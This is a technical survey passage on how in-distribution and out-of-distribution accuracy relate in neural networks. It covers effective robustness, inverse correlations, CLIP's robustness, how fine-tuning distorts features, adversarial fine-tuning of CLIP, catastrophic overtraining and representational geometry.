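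Suppose $m=1$ and $c=-0.5$. For a model with 84.1% ID accuracy, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69.1%. If the model scores 76%, its effective robustness is 6.9 points. For a model with 97.7% ID accuracy, the prediction is 93.3%, so a score of 92% means an effective robustness of −1.3 points. The second model is still 16 points more accurate on the shifted data. Effective robustness measures how far OOD accuracy is above or below what ID accuracy predicts, so a user who only wants correct answers should look at OOD accuracy itself.

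The line is good evidence that ID and OOD accuracy don't have to compete when the shift is mild.

### When the relation weakens or reverses

The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy breaks down on Camelyon17, where networks have to detect tumours in tissue images. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

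*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that the relation on the same images is sometimes reversed. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

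Spurious features can explain the reversal. At first a network learns features that work both in distribution (ID) and out of distribution (OOD), and both accuracies rise. Once it has learned those, relying more on a spurious feature can still raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Developers can miss it too, because they often keep the version with the highest ID accuracy and may discard the one that generalises best.

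Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region predicted the label in training but not in the OOD test. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together despite this spurious feature. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised every label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. When networks had not memorised all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early, the relation was weaker but still positive.

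A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the true answer. Suppose a linear classifier gives 1,000 irrelevant features weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a typical example has a score of 1. If new conditions move every feature by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by $1{,}000\times0.01\times0.2=2$ and the answer changes. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by only 0.06. Sanyal and colleagues proved that the error is large when the shift tends to oppose the weights, and they argue that a slight tendency is enough. In their experiments with linear models, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

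An attacker can choose the direction of every change, so the same weights would also make the classifier brittle. Memorised errors may therefore cause both adversarial brittleness and poor OOD accuracy, but they would not cause brittleness together with good OOD generalisation.

More recent tests also show that in-distribution (ID) accuracy is an unreliable guide. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied the related skill of detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than classifying them. Detection improved with ID accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of a standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, detection got very slightly worse as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08).

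### What varied training data add

Pretraining can move a network off the line, but only on some datasets. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the usual line on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but a different line on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

CLIP is the best-known case of high effective robustness. When OpenAI introduced it in 2021, its largest version and an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on ImageNet photographs. On drawings of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the classifier 25.2%. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. It classified the images "zero-shot", by choosing the caption that best matched each image from a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

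CLIP differs from the ordinary classifier in several ways, any of which could explain the 35-point gap. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues compared five of them: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of captions to classify, and the loss function. They found that the variety of the training data was the main cause and the other four contributed little or nothing.

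### How fine-tuning distorts features

Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy than training only a new last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods on ten distribution shifts and also tests training the last layer first and then the whole network.

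| What training changes | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The last layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how full fine-tuning can damage good features. Suppose the correct output is $2(x_1+x_2)$, and pretraining has already produced the feature $x_1+x_2$. The network computes

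$$v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

with $b_1=b_2=1$ from pretraining and a new last-layer weight $v$ that starts at 0. In every fine-tuning example, $x_2$ is 0. If only $v$ can change, training sets it to 2, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2, but $b_2$ has no gradient because $x_2$ is always 0. With very small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends with $b_1\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$. The network is now right on every training example, but for the input $(0,1)$ it gives 1.25 when the answer is 2.

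Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training inputs cover. The last layer adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Training the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network avoids most of this mismatch. In the example, $v$ is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to correct and the features don't change. Real pretrained features are imperfect, so full fine-tuning still changes them, but less.

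The experiments mostly support this explanation. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the representations of ID images only about 13% further than those of OOD images. Training the last layer first made both changes roughly 17 to 19 times smaller. Stopping early did not solve the problem, even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning then reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

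How much out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is lost in fine-tuning depends on the size of the shift and the quality of the pretrained features. When CLIP was adapted to ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 52.4% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, while training only the last layer scored 70.6%. On a new set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, full fine-tuning did slightly better, with 71.5% against 69.7%. Full fine-tuning also did better OOD than training only the last layer when the pretrained features were poor, since there was less useful information in them to lose.

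Another remedy works after fine-tuning has finished. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged each weight of the original network with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, every weight moves halfway back to its pretrained value. Averaging suits CLIP, which can classify images before fine-tuning, so both sets of weights give a working classifier. Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged network recovered much of the lost OOD accuracy and kept most of the gain in ID accuracy, or increased it. Running it takes no extra compute, because it is still a single network.

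The trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in fine-tuning therefore depends largely on how the model is fine-tuned. Training the last layer first improved both average ID and average OOD accuracy in the table, although on one satellite dataset it gave lower ID accuracy than full fine-tuning (51.8% against 56.5%).

### Making CLIP resist small perturbations

CLIP's broad generalisation does not make it robust to small perturbations, as the attacks on its recognition of cartoons and drawings showed. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make a small version of CLIP robust to them. They measured average zero-shot accuracy on 14 image collections, including pets, food, satellite images and textures, both on clean images and on images where AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 1/255.

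Most methods of adversarial fine-tuning attack ImageNet photographs and train CLIP to label them correctly. Xing and colleagues instead used a million images from the web and trained CLIP to match each attacked image to its own caption, as in its original training. They also penalised large changes to the network's outputs and features. The table compares their method with earlier ones that they ran themselves.

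| Data for adversarial fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet images without labels | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| ImageNet images with labels | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet images with labels, plus a penalty on changed outputs | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| Web images with captions | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Web images with captions, plus both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

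The best method gained almost 38 points of robust accuracy but lost about 6 points of clean accuracy. The loss varied by dataset and was 4 points on one set of everyday objects and 14 on satellite images. The method also protects mainly against very small perturbations. Robust accuracy dropped to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually targets 8/255.

One earlier method, which uses text to guide the network's attention, had 37.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, so the first result greatly overstated its robustness.

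Some of the lost clean accuracy probably comes from fine-tuning itself and not from learning to resist attacks. The method with ImageNet labels and one penalty raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 61.7%, but lowered it from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers often got wrong, and from 33.3% to 21.5% on ObjectNet. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern without any attacks. Fine-tuning on web images did not solve the problem. Average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet was 41.9% for the original CLIP, 32.7% after fine-tuning on ImageNet and 33.3% after fine-tuning on web images. Fine-tuning the same network on the same data without attacks would show how much of the loss comes from learning to resist them.

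The robustness carried over to shifted images quite well. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network withstood projected gradient descent on 64% of the ImageNet photographs and 60% of the shifted images that it classified correctly without an attack. For the network fine-tuned on web images, the figures were 59% and 62%. Both networks had lower robust accuracy on shifted images mainly because they classified fewer of them correctly even without an attack.

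Better training has already reduced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Adding only the penalty on changed features to the web-image method raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy at about 35%. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) used richer descriptions of the training images and reported robust accuracy comparable to that of the most robust earlier method, with clean accuracy more than 8 points higher. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), larger networks did better on both clean and attacked images. So the trade-off is not fixed at its present size, although none of these results shows that it can disappear.

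### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

More pretraining can make a network less robust to changes in its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The model kept improving as it trained on more text. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following them than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general tests. It performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

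Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where further pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. To find the cause, they pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, pretraining improved the models by more than it increased this damage, so the noisy models improved too. Later the increase in damage was larger than the improvement, and the noisy models got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

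A two-layer linear network shows why this can happen. It learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. In $d$ dimensions, learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ reduces the squared error by $\sigma^2$. But both layers now contain weights for this feature, and noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ in one layer is multiplied by the weights in the other. This adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error, so the net change is

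$$2d\gamma^2\sigma-\sigma^2.$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$, learning a feature of strength 5 removes 25 from the error and adds 10 to it. Learning a feature of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so it makes the noisy network worse. In this model, the weak features that a network learns late improve its ordinary performance but also make it more fragile to changes in its weights. This shared cause links fragility to performance on the pretraining task, not to OOD generalisation.

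Springer and colleagues also proved that enough pretraining always leads to this loss in the linear model if the new task differs sufficiently and nothing restrains fine-tuning. Penalising large changes delays the loss but makes the network worse at the new task. Real models are less predictable. A version of OLMo with 7 billion weights didn't show this decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

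The learning rate may be a more important cause than the number of tokens, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026). The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. Near a minimum with curvature $s$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1-\eta s|$. If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor exceeds 1 and the steps move away from the minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore keeps training out of minima with curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200. In minima this sharp, a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

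Rofin and colleagues found signs of this in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Its sensitivity to random weight changes also stayed flat during that time. When the learning rate began to fall, both this sensitivity and the amount the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped. The timing is persuasive, but Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. The falling learning rate also cannot be a simple explanation for all the damage, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still saw more damage after longer training. However, the longer runs did spend more steps at low learning rates.

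The learning rate in fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights until they fitted the new data equally well. Those trained with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities, and their representations changed less.

Developers can also prepare for fine-tuning during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a higher peak learning rate, or an optimiser that avoids sharp minima, made small language models less sensitive to weight changes in the direction of fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay in pretraining improved results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, and that the best pretrained model was not always the best after fine-tuning. Pretraining choices that help a model tolerate changes to its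 weights may not help it handle changed inputs. In the small vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, strong weight decay crowded the classes into fewer dimensions and made attacks follow interference more closely.

### Does the geometry of representations predict both?

If ID accuracy doesn't reliably predict OOD accuracy, a network's representations might predict it better. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for measurements on ID images that predict how well a network's features transfer to new classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze the features and trained a new last layer on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

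The effective dimension of each class was among the best predictors of how well a network transferred. A network turns its pictures of dogs into a cloud of points, and the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions the cloud extends in, counting those that matter for separating dogs from other classes. Networks with a higher dimension transferred better, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 within five network designs. Squeezing every dog towards a single point does no harm when the only task is to tell dogs from cats, but it discards differences that a later task may need, such as those between breeds.

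Chou and colleagues then applied their measures to 20 standard designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were more accurate on ImageNet. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the set that transferred better to nine other image collections only 37% of the time, compared with 73% for choosing by the geometric measures. The two sets came from different training recipes, so dimension may reflect something else in the recipe that helps transfer. Like Salman and colleagues' results, these concern transfer and are only indirect evidence about OOD accuracy.

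*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a broader theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung that predicts generalisation from four properties of a network's activity: how closely it follows meaningful variables, how many dimensions it occupies, whether different variables have separate directions, and how well the signal is separated from noise. The theory suggests that a compressed representation works best when examples are few, and a higher-dimensional one when they are plentiful. Its formula predicted performance in artificial networks and in recordings from rats and monkeys. Improving one property can worsen another, so two networks can generalise equally well for different reasons.

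Neither project tested adversarial robustness, but other work suggests that some of these properties would predict it better than others. Giving variables separate directions should help, because it reduces the interference that attackers exploit. The effect of dimension is harder to guess. A network with more dimensions has more room to keep features apart, but in Elimadi's experiments adversarial training made networks drop weak features, which would lower the dimension. Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained networks nevertheless transferred better than ordinary ones.

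Geometry measured on natural images also cannot determine robustness by itself. Suppose one pixel is black in every natural photograph, and a network gives it a very large weight. The pixel contributes nothing to the representation of any natural image, so all four properties are the same as if the weight were zero. But an attacker can still change the network's answer by brightening the pixel slightly. A fair test would measure how the representations of natural images are arranged and how they move under attack, and compare both with robust accuracy in the same networks.
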